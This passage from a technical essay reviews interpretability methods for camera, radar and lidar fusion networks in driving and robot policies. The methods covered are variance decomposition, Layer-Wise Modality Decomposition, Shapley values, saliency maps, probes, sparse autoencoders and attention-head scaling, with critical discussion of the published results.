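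| Image | 14.3% |
| Route intent | 26.1% |
| Past motion | 24.0% |
| Intent × past motion | 16.9% |
| Image × intent | 7.2% |
| Image × past motion | 6.9% |
| Image × intent × past motion | 4.4% |

Interactions account for about 35 per cent of the variance, including 18.5 percentage points from interactions that involve the image. Gagvani and colleagues conclude that the features combine visual evidence with the intent and the car's motion instead of just copying those inputs forward. An interaction between image and intent could be useful because a red arrow for the left-turn lane matters if the car is turning left but not if it is going straight.

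These shares depend on the inputs the researchers chose. Real driving is mostly straight ahead, so intent would vary less than in this test and explain less of the variance. A wider range of speeds might increase the share for past motion. We therefore cannot compare these shares directly with those of another network.

#### From features to braking

Gagvani and colleagues also checked whether features that respond to the scene affect what the car does. They edited images to turn green lights red, add stop signs or add pedestrians, and recorded how each feature changed. Separately, they increased one feature at a time and recorded how much more or less the planner braked.

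If the features represented reasons to stop, those that rose after such an edit should also increase braking. The direction matched in 61 per cent of cases, and the correlation between the two effects was r = 0.172. This relationship is weak, although the paper describes it as consistent positive alignment. A feature's response to the edit explains only about 3 per cent of the variation in its effect on braking, and random directions would match about half the time. The paper acknowledges that some visually responsive features do not have a clear corresponding effect on braking.

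Individual features can still have strong effects. Increasing one of them raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and the effect had the same direction in all the scenes where the feature was most active. Features that tend to be active together also formed four groups that identified the route intent in 98.3 per cent of scenes. The planner receives the intent as an input and only has to preserve it, which makes this accuracy less impressive.

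A small added module that used the features to re-rank the planner's 50 paths reduced the path error by 3.44 per cent, compared with 2.74 per cent for a module that used the original activations. All of these tests used recorded drives, so they do not show how the planner would behave when its decisions affected what happened next.

#### An untrained network as a control

A high interaction share is no evidence of correct binding, because non-linear layers produce interaction terms whether or not they combine anything sensibly. For two fair bits, the cut-off sum max(0, c + l − 1) from the section on fusion layers is the AND feature above, with one third of its variance in the interaction. The share would be the same if c came from the pedestrian and l from a tree across the road.

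The sparse autoencoder adds its own non-linear steps by scaling each vector to a standard length and keeping at most 24 of the 384 features active. If a change of intent strongly activates some features, these can push others out of the 24, including features that depend on the image. This could create an interaction between image and intent even if the planner had only added the two. Measuring the planner's original activations as well would show how much of the 35 per cent comes from the autoencoder.

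An untrained network would provide a baseline. Researchers could randomize all of the planner's weights except those in the image encoder, which Gagvani and colleagues took ready-trained and left unchanged. They could then train a new autoencoder on the randomized planner's activations and repeat the 54,000 runs. If this planner also had 18.5 points of interaction with the image, that figure would reflect the architecture and not anything the planner had learned. Gagvani and colleagues ran careful controls for their path-ranking module but did not run this one.

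The baseline needs several sets of random weights. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026), which maps geometric structures in the activations of small networks, compared each trained network with three untrained copies on the same inputs. The structures in the untrained copies varied widely in size between copies and were not consistently smaller than those in the trained networks.

Even a clear difference from the baseline would not establish binding. To test for binding in a camera-lidar network, researchers could measure the interaction with the lidar points on the pedestrian, then move those points several metres away and measure it again. A network that binds correctly should combine the pedestrian's image features much more strongly with the matching points than with the displaced ones.

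### Integrated information

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi proposed integrated information, written Φ, as a measure of consciousness, which is a separate question from whether a perception system has an integrated state. Φ measures how much a system does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. To calculate it, we find the division of the system that makes the least difference and measure that difference. Tononi's example is a digital camera whose chip has a million photodiodes. The chip can be in an enormous number of states, but each photodiode responds only to its own light, so cutting the chip into a million pieces would change nothing and Φ is zero. Researchers do not compute Φ for networks of the size used in driving because they would have to compare every possible division. The 512 numbers in TransFuser's summary alone can be split into two groups in 2⁵¹¹ − 1 ways, a number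 with 154 digits. In later versions of the theory, Φ is also zero for any network whose signals only flow forward, so a fusion network that processes each frame separately would have a Φ of zero however strongly its sensors interact.

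## Tracing each sensor's contribution layer by layer

Variance decomposition describes how a network behaves over thousands of input combinations, but an engineer investigating one wrong detection in a recording needs to know how much each sensor contributed to that output. Park and colleagues developed Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition (LMD) for this purpose. It splits every activation from the fusion layer onwards into a camera part, a radar or lidar part, and a remainder.

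### Two passes through the network

In a linear network, separating the sensors' contributions would be easy, because each sensor's data could pass through separately and the results would add up to the full output. Activation functions such as ReLU prevent this, as do normalisation layers that rescale features using statistics of the current input. LMD replaces both with multiplication by fixed numbers, which it obtains by running the network twice.

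In the first pass, the original network processes the complete input from all sensors. For each unit in an activation layer, LMD records the ratio

k = output / (input + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. For ReLU, k is 1 if the unit fired and 0 if it did not, so the first pass stores an on-off pattern. LMD also stores the variance that each LayerNorm layer computed. BatchNorm, another common normalisation layer, uses statistics saved during training, so it is already linear apart from its constants.

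In the second pass, LMD multiplies by the stored k instead of applying the activation function, and normalises with the stored variance. Each part can now travel through the network separately. A unit that receives h_camera + h_radar + h_rest passes on k × h_camera, k × h_radar and k × h_rest, so at every layer

F(camera, radar) = h_camera + h_radar + h_rest

The sum equals the original activation, because with the complete input the linear network repeats the original calculation. The network's constants go into h_rest.

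Suppose a ReLU unit receives 0.8 from the camera, −0.3 from the radar and 0.1 from constants. The total is 0.6, so k is 1 and all three parts pass through unchanged. If the radar part were −1.2, the total would be −0.3, k would be 0, and all three parts, including the camera's 0.8, would become 0.

### The replacement test

Park and colleagues tested LMD on SimpleBEV, a model that places camera and radar (or lidar) features on a top-down grid, concatenates them, and marks the areas that vehicles occupy. In each of 6,019 frames from nuScenes, they replaced one sensor's data with data from other frames and calculated how strongly each sensor's contribution to the output correlated with its original value. They wanted a low correlation for the replaced sensor and a high one for the other.

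| Sensors and method | Radar/lidar replaced: radar/lidar part | Radar/lidar replaced: camera part | Camera replaced: radar/lidar part | Camera replaced: camera part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar and camera, undecomposed | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.22 | 0.09 |
| Radar and camera, LMD | 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.15 |
| Lidar and camera, undecomposed | 0.41 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.11 |
| Lidar and camera, LMD | 0.09 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

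The paper concludes that LMD isolates each modality's influence, while the undecomposed network's predictions still mix these influences. With camera, radar and lidar together, the part belonging to the one unchanged sensor again correlated 1.00 with its former value. The paper also tests versions that freeze only the activations or only the normalisation, but reports identical mean correlations for both sensor pairs, which looks like a copying error.

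The scores of 1.00 are much less impressive than they look, because LMD kept the values it had stored from the original frame throughout the test. This made the camera part a fixed linear function of the camera features, so new radar data could not affect it. A SimpleBEV network with random weights would also score 1.00.

The low correlations are slightly more informative, since they show that constants do not dominate a sensor's part. When Park and colleagues divided BatchNorm's constants evenly among the parts instead of leaving them in the remainder, the radar part's correlation after a radar replacement rose from 0.15 to 0.50. Beyond that, a low correlation mainly confirms that different radar data produce different results. Park and colleagues recommend using these metrics to check explanations before deployment, but almost any network would pass half of the check.

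A harder test would repeat the first pass after each replacement, so that the on-off pattern could change with the new data. The undecomposed network comes closer because it recalculates everything. In that network, the camera part's correlation fell to 0.76 when the radar data changed. The paper gives no formula for the separate parts in this baseline, so we can't tell how much interaction the drop reflects. The drop still suggests that the camera's effect depended on the radar, which LMD's correlation of 1.00 can neither confirm nor rule out.

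### The same split for two different units

The logical "and" from the section on fusion layers is max(0, c + r − 1), where c is 1 if the camera detects something in a cell, r is 1 if the radar does, and each is 0 otherwise. Its output comes entirely from the combination of the two inputs.

When c = r = 1, LMD records k = 1 for this unit and splits its output of 1 into 1 from the camera, 1 from the radar and −1 from the remainder. LMD gives the same split for a unit that outputs c + r − 1 without a cut-off and therefore has no interaction.

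If the radar return disappears and LMD keeps its stored values, the camera part stays at 1. If we repeat the first pass without the radar return, the unit with the cut-off no longer fires, k becomes 0, and the camera part falls to 0 even though the image hasn't changed. LMD produces a clean split whether or not the sensors interact, so a clean split isn't evidence against an integrated state.

The exact sum doesn't settle how to divide credit between the sensors either. Park and colleagues also tried dividing the remainder at each activation according to the size of the two sensor parts. For our unit with the cut-off, this rule takes 0.5 from each sensor, leaving 0.5, 0.5 and 0, which also add up to 1. In the radar-camera test, this version scored 0.08 and 0.18 for the replaced sensors and 1.00 for the unchanged ones. The standard version scored 0.05, 0.15 and 1.00, so the test can hardly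 distinguish between the two rules, even though they allocate credit quite differently.

### Where the interactions go

Most of the interaction between sensors in a network like SimpleBEV is in the stored pattern of which units are on or off. Both sensors together determine this pattern, but LMD treats it as given and doesn't attribute it to either of them.

The pattern visibly affects the remainder. When Park and colleagues ran the frozen network with no sensor features, its output still showed some ability to locate vehicles. Constants alone contain no information about the street, but these had passed through a pattern set by the complete scene. The researchers describe the remainder as a mixture of constant effects and high-order interactions, which come largely from the activation layers.

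The pattern probably also explains why the camera part still resembled its old value after the researchers replaced the images in the lidar-camera model. The table gives a similarity of 0.44, compared with 0.11 in the undecomposed network. The new images had to pass through units that the old images and lidar data had switched on or off.

Attention creates another kind of interaction because it multiplies features from different sensors. Suppose the camera contributes 2 to a query and a constant contributes 1, while the radar contributes 3 to the key. Their product is (2 + 1) × 3 = 9. LMD assigns the constant's share, 1 × 3 = 3, to the radar. The other 2 × 3 = 6 depends on both camera and radar, so LMD cannot assign it to either and leaves it in the remainder. Park and colleagues applied this rule to CRN, a radar-camera model with attention, and again obtained correlations of 1.00 for the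 unchanged sensor. They acknowledge that these products need further study.

### Shapley values over sensors

Shapley values offer another way to divide the credit, and they respond to interaction. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are sensors. A sensor's value is the average change it makes to a chosen payoff V when it joins each possible group of the others:

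φ_i = Σ_S [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [V(S with i) − V(S)]

where n is the number of sensors and S runs over all groups that exclude sensor i. With two sensors this becomes

φ_camera = ½ [V(both) − V(radar) + V(camera) − V(none)]

*SHAPE* (Hu, Li and Zhou, 2022) adds a cooperation score, V(both) − V(camera) − V(radar) + V(none), which has the same form as the interaction I we calculated for fusion layers. If we use a unit's output as the payoff, the two scores separate the units that LMD could not.

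| Unit, with c = r = 1 | LMD: camera, radar, remainder | Shapley: camera, radar | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| max(0, c + r − 1) | 1, 1, −1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1 |
| c + r − 1 | 1, 1, −1 | 1, 1 | 0 |

The Shapley values alone can't show whether the sensors cooperate, because they divide what the sensors produce by cooperating among them. Two sensors that each contribute half on their own would also get 0.5 and 0.5. Only the cooperation score shows the difference. Hu and colleagues use accuracy as their payoff, so a threshold at the output can again make a plain sum look like interaction.

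The choice of payoff also determines what the values mean. *SHAPE* measures how much a modality helps a model predict correctly. *Dr. SHAP-AV* (2026), which studies speech recognition from sound and lip movements, measures each modality's effect on the prediction, whether or not the prediction is correct. An engineer investigating a false alarm needs the second kind of payoff, because the sensor that caused the alarm should get a high value. When a model predicts quantities such as positions, *Towards Balanced Multi-Modal Learning in 3D Human Pose Estimation* (2025) warns that payoffs based on the usual error measures may not reflect how informative a modality is.

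Removing a sensor also requires choosing what the network receives in its place. Hu and colleagues use zeros when one modality is missing. When both are missing, they skip the network and assume the most common answer, because the network's response to all-zero input depends on chance details of training. LMD also sets features to zero, but it largely avoids this problem because it does so only in the frozen network, where a zero contributes nothing and the activation functions cannot react to unusual input.

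#### The comparison with LMD

Shapley values require a run for every on-off combination of the sensors, which means 2¹² = 4,096 runs for the 12 separate sensors in nuScenes (six cameras, five radars and a lidar). Random sampling reduces the number of runs but gives only an approximate answer. LMD needs two passes regardless of the number of sensors, so it saves little computation with two sensors but a lot with twelve.

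Park and colleagues applied their replacement test to SHAP, a widely used method based on Shapley values. They also tried a combination in which LMD first splits the output and SHAP then divides the remainder between the sensors.

| Replaced sensor and part measured | SHAP | LMD and SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Radar replaced, camera part | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Camera replaced, radar part | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Lidar replaced, camera part | 0.71 | 0.92 |
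| Camera replaced, lidar part | 0.72 | 0.91 |

They count higher correlations as better separation. But if a network only added a camera term to a radar term, the camera's Shapley value would not depend on the radar data, and SHAP would also score 1.00. Its score of 0.69 may therefore correctly reflect interaction between the sensors. In our unit with the cut-off, the camera's value falls from 0.5 to 0 when the radar return disappears, because the camera then has no actual effect. The 0.69 would be stronger evidence that SHAP separates the sensors less well if we knew that no threshold or other non-linear output step had affected it.

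### Saliency maps

A saliency map marks the pixels or lidar cells that influenced an output most. In *Towards Trustworthy and Explainable AI for Perception Models*, Beemelmanns, Sharifi and colleagues (2026) derive such maps from the attention weights of CMT, a lidar-camera detector. Each of CMT's object queries attends to 32,400 lidar tokens and 24,000 image tokens. The researchers average the weights over six layers and eight attention heads, and calculate each sensor's share of the total attention.

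To check the attention maps, the researchers masked the most-attended image and lidar regions first and recorded how the detection score fell as the masked share grew. A smaller area under this curve means a faster fall. The area was 12.2 for attention, 52.2 for random masking and 17.3 for Grad-CAM, which weights a layer's features by how strongly the output would respond to a small change in them. When the researchers masked the least-attended regions first, the score fell most slowly for attention, with an area of 65.7 compared with 60.5 for Grad-CAM and 52.5 for random masking. So the attention maps find regions that matter to the detector.

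These tests masked both sensors together, so they don't validate the sensor shares. If a query attended equally to every token, the lidar would get 32,400 / 56,400, or 57 per cent, because it has more tokens, and each of the six cameras would get 7 per cent. An attention weight also leaves out the size of the value it multiplies. A weight of 0.6 on a value of 0.1 adds 0.06, while a weight of 0.4 on a value of 2 adds 0.8. After the first layer, a query already contains information from both sensors, so lidar data may be why it attends to a particular part of an image. Beemelmanns and colleagues note that raw attention does not always reflect causal influence. Their prototype car, which displays the maps live, ran on lidar alone, so the comparison between sensors has not yet been tested there.

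Most saliency methods for object detectors score pixels one at a time. *Explaining Object Detectors via Collective Contribution of Pixels* argues that these methods miss effects that pixels have only in combination, and uses Shapley values and interactions between pixels to capture them. Scoring a group of pixels and a group of lidar points separately misses their combined effects in the same way.

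| Method | Main assumption | Cost per frame |
|---|---|---|
| LMD | The on-off pattern needs no attribution | Two forward passes |
| Shapley values over n sensors | A substitute input can stand for an absent sensor | 2ⁿ forward passes, fewer with sampling |
| Attention weights | A large weight means a large influence | Almost nothing beyond the normal pass |
| Grad-CAM | The response to a small change reflects a feature's importance | One forward and one backward pass |
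| Random masking | The network treats masked data as missing data | Many forward passes |

### Diagnosing a single wrong detection

LMD is most useful for finding the source of a false alarm. Suppose SimpleBEV marks a vehicle in an empty lane with a score of 2.0, and LMD splits this into −0.5 from the camera, 3.1 from the radar and −0.6 from the remainder. The camera features lowered the score, but the radar features raised it by more. An engineer would look at the radar returns in that area first, and might find a reflection from a guard rail. Park and colleagues show real frames in which a vehicle appears in one sensor's part but not the other's, sometimes correctly and sometimes not. They can also apply Grad-CAM to the radar part alone to see which radar features mattered.

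The engineer still has to confirm what the split suggests by deleting the suspicious radar returns and running the original network again. Without the radar part, the frozen network would give −0.5 − 0.6 = −1.1, and the vehicle would disappear. If the original network still marks a vehicle, deleting the returns must have switched other units on or off, and the split for the original frame was a poor predictor of the result without the radar.

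Missed objects are harder to diagnose because a unit that doesn't fire passes nothing to later layers. If a half-hidden pedestrian contributes 0.4 through the camera and 0.4 through the lidar to a unit with a constant of −1, the total is −0.2 and LMD sets all three parts to zero. The output then looks as if neither sensor provided any evidence. The engineer has to examine the parts just before the activation, where both 0.4 contributions are still visible, and may have to search many layers to find the unit responsible.

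An alternative to tracing a fusion model layer by layer is to run a separate detector for each sensor and compare which objects each one finds. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) did this in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* because they consider the learned weights of fusion models impossible to audit. Of 187,544 labelled objects in nuScenes, both detectors found 37.8 per cent, only the lidar detector found 22.4 per cent, only the camera detector found 8.6 per cent, and neither found the rest. The share found only by the camera detector was 16.8 per cent for traffic cones and 2.9 per cent for trucks. Such figures help engineers decide in advance where to distrust a sensor, although they change with the choice of detectors.

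Comparing separately trained models doesn't explain what a particular fused model did. Park and colleagues warn that if a fused model detects an object that a camera-only model misses, crediting the radar would be a clear error, because the two models learned from different inputs. The fused model's camera features may have been enough to detect the object.

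## Reading and editing the fused state

Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition divides an activation into camera and radar parts but doesn't identify what the activation represents, such as an object's distance or class. Probes can read such properties from the fused state, and editing the state can show whether the network uses them.

### Linear probes and their controls

A linear probe estimates a quantity from a vector of activations h with a weighted sum:

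ŷ = w · h + b

Researchers freeze the network, record h in thousands of scenes where they know the pedestrian's distance, and choose w and b to minimise the squared error. They keep the probe linear so that it can't do much computation of its own. A large non-linear probe might compute the distance from image features even if the network never did.

Linear probes often work well. *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Interpretable and Steerable Features in VLA Models* (Swann, McGranahan and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier study of OpenVLA, a vision-language-action (VLA) model that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In that study, probes for object positions and actions exceeded 90 per cent accuracy at most layers.

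A probe's high accuracy means little without controls. Consecutive frames from one drive are nearly identical, so if a random split puts one frame in the training set and the next in the test set, the probe can succeed by memorising the street. Motzkus and Bernhard (2026), in *Driving the Wrong Way*, therefore tested their probes on whole drives left out of training. They also lowered the score of any set of features from which a probe could identify the recording. Researchers can also compare the results with those from an untrained network of the same design, because random layers often preserve enough of the input for a probe to find a pedestrian. Another control is to train the probe on arbitrary labels. If it learns those as easily as real distances, it has enough capacity to memorise its examples. Drivers also slow down when something is close ahead, so a probe for distance should do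 much better than an estimate based only on the car's speed.

A probe that passes all these checks may still read information that the network does not use. Suppose the fused state contains two numbers, the lidar's distance estimate h₁ and the camera's distance estimate h₂, and the planner uses only h₂. A probe can read h₁ perfectly even though h₁ has no effect on the car.

Researchers can edit the fused state h to test whether a car uses the distance that a probe reads from it. Replacing h with h + a w / (w · w), where w is the probe's weight vector, changes the reading by exactly a. They can lower the reading from 30 to 20 metres in this way and check whether the car brakes harder. *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso, Swann and colleagues) applies similar edits to robot policies and reports that very small changes reliably steered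 the robot's actions while the policy was running.

### One probe, two sensors

Probes can also test whether content is shared between sensors. With only the camera on, researchers train a probe to read the pedestrian's distance from the fused state. They then apply the same probe to the state produced with only the lidar on.

Suppose again that the fused state has two numbers and the pedestrian is 30 metres away.

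| Network | State from camera alone | State from lidar alone | Camera-trained probe, w = (1, 0), on lidar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared variable | (30, 0) | (30, 0) | 30 |
| Separate variables | (30, 0) | (0, 30) | 0 |

A new probe trained on the lidar's activations would succeed in both networks, which makes it a useful upper limit. A single probe trained on both kinds of activation would also succeed in both, because it could use w = (1, 1), so the researchers have to keep the lidar runs out of the training data. They may adjust the constant b afterwards, because switching off a sensor can shift the whole state by a fixed amount.

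Position is a poor probing target in a bird's-eye-view grid, because a probe that only detects which cells are active will find the pedestrian with either sensor. Her class or direction of travel would be a harder test. Position is a better target in a summary without a map, such as TransFuser's 512 numbers.

The test also relies on blank inputs, so it works best on a network that has seen them in training. But dropping sensors during training rewards the network for producing interchangeable estimates, as UniBEV's design showed, and may create the shared content that the probe detects. Passing the test would not show interaction either, because a tracker would pass simply by storing distances from both sensors in the same field.

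Motzkus and Bernhard, Gagvani and colleagues, and Park and colleagues examined the internals of driving networks, but none reports this test. The closest results use a network's own output layers in place of a probe. One version of UniBEV was trained with both sensors and with cameras alone, and still scored 45.5 mAP with lidar alone. However, its output layers were trained on lidar features alongside camera features, so they could have learned the equivalent of w = (1, 1). Chaudhuri and colleagues filled gaps in hospital data with the code of another input with almost no loss in performance, but they had trained the codes to be interchangeable.

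### How a sparse autoencoder learns its features

A probe finds only what researchers already know to look for. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels and can separate features that share neurons, as in the polysemantic neurons described earlier. *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026) explains that robot policies mix features this way because of superposition, meaning that they represent far more quantities than a layer has coordinates.

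The autoencoder turns an activation vector x into a code z with one number per feature, then rebuilds the vector from that code:

z = TopK(E(x)), x̂ = Dz, loss = ‖x − x̂‖²

E is the encoder, and each column of D is one feature's direction. TopK keeps the k largest numbers and sets the rest to zero. Training adjusts E and D to reduce the loss. An older version omits TopK and adds a penalty to the loss, λ(|z₁| + … + |z_m|), which pushes most of the code towards zero.

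Suppose the dictionary has three features, with the directions (1, 0) for a pedestrian, (0, 1) for a van and (0.6, 0.8) for a cyclist, and the network produces x = (1.2, 1.6). If the autoencoder can use only one feature, it should use the cyclist at strength 2, which reconstructs x exactly. The pedestrian feature alone would leave a squared error of 1.6² = 2.56. But a scene with a pedestrian at strength 1.2 and a van at strength 1.6 would produce the same vector, and the autoencoder would again output the cyclist feature. Researchers therefore have to check each feature's label against the scenes that activate it.

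Some features stop activating during training. To revive these "dead" features, Swann and colleagues add a second loss that trains them to reconstruct what the active ones miss.

### "Car ahead" in two driving planners

Motzkus and Bernhard trained sparse autoencoders on two driving planners, GTRS and iPAD. Both planners use only camera images and ego status, so the study examines how a planner uses its state, not how it merges different kinds of sensor. Each planner rates candidate paths and chooses the best. GTRS has a separate output head for each part of the rating, such as collisions, progress and traffic lights, while iPAD predicts one overall rating.

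The researchers attached the autoencoder to the vector that each planner computes for a candidate path just before rating it. For GTRS they chose 256 features, with up to 64 active at once. They grouped features that behaved alike and looked at the scenes that activated them most. One group responded to a car ahead, and the features in it varied in how sensitive they were to the car's distance, type and colour.

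They then measured each feature's influence by activation patching, which replaces an internal value during a run and records the effect. Here, they replaced a feature zᵢ with its average over the dataset:

influence on a head = average of |f(z) − f(z with zᵢ set to its average)|

The "car ahead" features influenced every head of GTRS, including those for staying on the road and obeying traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard attribute the effect on the traffic light head to a correlation in the data, since there is often a junction when a car is close ahead. When they switched from the best paths to paths that would probably hit the car, the features' influence on the collision heads grew substantially.

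The finding about every head is weaker than it looks. The researchers kept a connection if its influence exceeded a set fraction of the largest influence on that head. Their description leaves open whether they took this maximum over the "car ahead" features alone. If they did, every head would keep at least one connection, however weak its influence. The result for colliding paths is more informative because it compares the same features under two conditions.

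#### Suppressing three features

Motzkus and Bernhard also set three GTRS features to zero permanently. They chose one because it had a negative influence on several heads, and the other two because they correlated closely with the first and also influenced several heads. They don't identify the three as "car ahead" features. The table shows NAVSIM scores from 0 to 1, with the autoencoder in place.

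| Measure | All features | Three suppressed |
|---|---|---|
| Overall score | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |
| Staying on the drivable area | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Correct driving direction | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Safe time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic lights | 0.999 | 0.999 |

The edited planner also beat the original planner without an autoencoder, which scored 0.524. The edited planner drove more cautiously, covering less distance but staying on the road more often.

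Inserting an autoencoder can itself change the score by a similar amount, though. Motzkus and Bernhard tried five versions that differed only in the number of features and how many could be active. All five preserved at least 96.5 per cent of the variance in the planner's activations, but the planner's overall score ranged from 0.418 to 0.552. The edited planner still scored above that range. However, they don't report the effect of editing three randomly chosen features, so we can't tell how much of the gain depended on choosing these three.

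#### One planner, several heads

The study provides limited evidence of common use. All the GTRS heads read the same vector by design, and the patching results suggest that several of them respond to its "car ahead" features. But the heads all belong to one planner, and Motzkus and Bernhard did not test whether a list of detected objects or a forecast would omit the car when its features disappeared. The planner also computes a separate vector for every candidate path, so its "car ahead" features describe a combination of street and path. The scores after suppression don't strengthen this evidence, because they all rate the planner's final path and a single change of path can alter all of them.

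The iPAD planner showed a clearer failure. When the researchers removed its rear camera, no feature activation changed. They also found no measurable gradient from the planner's prediction back to that camera, which means small changes to the rear image had no measurable effect on the plan. They suggest either omitting the camera or forcing the model to use it during training.

A camera neglected in training would normally still have at least a faint effect, so the complete lack of one may have another cause. iPAD collects image features around its candidate paths, which mostly lie ahead of the car, so it may never collect any from the rear image. In either case, the state this planner uses contains nothing from the rear camera.

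### Memorised features in robot policies

Such features may reflect memorised training data rather than general concepts. Swann and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on several layers of two robot policies, OpenVLA and π0.5, and found that most features corresponded to memorised sequences from particular training demonstrations. Memorised features typically stay active for much of an episode in a few very similar scenes, while general features, such as one for grasping, switch on briefly at the same kind of event in many different scenes. Increasing a general feature's activation produced behaviour that matched its meaning, even in other tasks.

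Training on small robot datasets increased memorisation, while larger and more varied datasets produced more general features. Memorisation could also be a problem with NAVSIM, which contains many frames from the same drives. Motzkus and Bernhard warn that large dictionaries may learn individual scenarios. If a feature responds to both camera and lidar data from the pedestrian beside our van, it could be a shared "pedestrian" feature or a memory of that street. Researchers can tell these apart by checking whether the feature also responds to pedestrians in other drives, with either sensor.

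*Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) also studies such policies. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) argues that probes alone don't provide a reusable set of features for comparing models, and uses sparse autoencoders on activations for the current image, the imagined future and the planned action. A similar comparison in a car could track information about the pedestrian from perception to planning.

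### Inserting a pedestrian into an empty street

Researchers can also test directly whether modules share the fused state by patching in features from another scene. They would run the network on a scene with a pedestrian, copy the fused features from the grid cells around her, and insert them into the same cells during a run on an empty street. The sensors in the second run record no pedestrian, so any module that responds as if one were there must have got the information from the edited state.

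Suppose our car is travelling at 10 m/s. The inserted pedestrian is 30 metres ahead and three metres to the side of the lane, walking towards it at 1.5 m/s. She will enter the lane after two seconds, and the car would reach her after three. To stop within 30 metres, it must brake at 10² / (2 × 30) = 1.7 m/s² or more. In a system with common use, the three modules should respond as follows.

| Inserted features | Detection | Prediction | Planning |
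|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian walking towards the lane | Pedestrian at 30 m | Enters the lane after 2 s | Brakes at 1.7 m/s² or more |
| Pedestrian standing still | Pedestrian at 30 m | Stays on the pavement | Brakes gently or not at all |
| Empty pavement from the donor scene | No object | No path | No change |

If the detector lists the walking pedestrian and the forecast moves her into the lane, but the car continues at 10 m/s, that is evidence against common use of the fused state. The planner must then rely on other variables, such as features it takes directly from the cameras. If the car brakes equally hard in all three rows, the planner is probably reacting to the unnatural edge of the patch. The opposite edit, which replaces a real pedestrian's features with empty pavement, shows whether any module has another source of information about her.

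A consistent response shows common use, but the inserted state could have come from the camera alone. To test whether the sensors interact, researchers can make four donor states: one with both sensors, one with only the camera, one with only the lidar, and one with neither. If the resulting braking is 1.7, 0.2, 0.3 and 0 m/s², the interaction is 1.7 − 0.2 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.2 m/s². A braking threshold could produce the same numbers even if the fused state only added the two sensors' contributions, so researchers should repeat the calculation on the fused features.

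The size and timing of the patch also matter. Convolutions spread an object's features over neighbouring cells, so a small patch may cut off part of the pedestrian and a large one may include the van. A network with memory may filter out a pedestrian who appears for only one frame, which would be sensible. The researchers would then have to insert the pedestrian along a plausible path over several frames.

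Motzkus and Bernhard replaced features with their averages rather than inserting objects from other scenes. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang studied three robot policies over more than 25,000 episodes, combining activation injection with probes and sparse autoencoders. They report that vision dominates the other inputs. This shows which input matters most to those policies, but a network that relies heavily on one input can still store it in a state that all its modules use.

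### When the image and the caption disagree

Vision-language models answer questions about images. In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) gave four of these models images with false captions, such as a dog labelled as a cat, and asked either what the image showed or what the caption said. Conflicts lowered accuracy in almost every case, mostly because the models answered from the source they weren't asked about. InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision favoured the image, while Qwen2.5-VL favoured the caption on some sets of images.

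The models retained information about both the image and the caption. On Pascal VOC, a collection of photographs, linear probes could read the class of each from the later layers of all four models. Another probe could detect with nearly perfect accuracy whether the two classes matched. Hua and colleagues point out that these results don't show that the models use the information appropriately.

The success of the probe for matches is also good evidence that the image and caption interact. As in the earlier task of matching textures with colours, a linear classifier can't separate matches from mismatches if the state only adds an image term and a caption term, so the model must have combined the two inputs non-linearly before the probed layer. A similar probe could test whether a driving network represents agreement between its camera and lidar.

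#### Scaling single attention heads

A transformer layer runs several attention operations in parallel, each called an attention head. Hua and colleagues multiplied the output of one head at a time in Qwen2.5-VL and found three kinds of head. "Router" heads promote whichever source the question is about, while image heads always promote the image and caption heads always promote the caption. The table shows the percentage of correct answers when they multiplied the output of one head of each kind by ten.

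| Images and question | Unchanged | Router head | Image head | Caption head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, what is in the image? | 34.5 | 44.5 | 47.5 | 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10, what does the caption say? | 98.3 | 98.1 | 90.5 | 99.3 |
| Pascal VOC, what is in the image? | 91.7 | 95.2 | 96.3 | 73.5 |
| Pascal VOC, what does the caption say? | 86.0 | 92.3 | 55.0 | 96.3 |

The researchers chose the heads using Pascal VOC, so the CIFAR-10 results show that the heads' roles carry over to other images. Even so, amplifying the image head tenfold on CIFAR-10 left more than half the answers about the image wrong.

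Ortu, Jin and colleagues (*When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, 2025) studied conflicts between an image and the knowledge stored in a model's weights. They showed models strange pictures, such as a wolf howling at the sun, with sentences to complete ("The wolf is howling at the"). With the picture present, the model LLaVA-NeXT preferred the usual answer ("moon") in only 27 per cent of cases. The researchers then changed the attention weights of two groups of 20 heads, one that favoured stored knowledge and one that favoured the image. Depending on the direction of the change, the share of usual answers rose to 74 per cent or fell to 16 per cent. Changing 100 random heads in the same way had little effect.

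#### Selecting or weighting

Scaling these heads can't show whether they choose between separate representations or weight parts of a single one. Suppose the final state is a × image + b × caption. A head could increase a by fetching more from a separate store of image information or by amplifying image information already in a common state, and the model's answer would change in the same way.

In Ortu and colleagues' study, the heads that favoured the image devoted about 60 per cent of their attention to image patches, compared with 22 per cent for the average head. Removing the patches they attended to most also restored many of the usual answers. These heads apparently bring in visual information late in the network, which looks more like selection. But they aren't the only route for it, because weakening their attention to the image didn't change accuracy on an ordinary visual question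 test.

Hua and colleagues' results fit weighting better. They grouped the states of the final layer into clusters and checked whether the clusters followed the image or the caption. The more closely the clusters followed the requested source, the more accurate the answers were (r = 0.94 across models, datasets and questions). Amplifying the router head usually shifted the clusters towards the requested source as well. But a state can contain both sources, and even a comparison between them, while the answer comes almost entirely from one. Similarly, a car's fused state could represent a conflict between camera and lidar while the planner follows the camera.

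### Tests for a shared workspace

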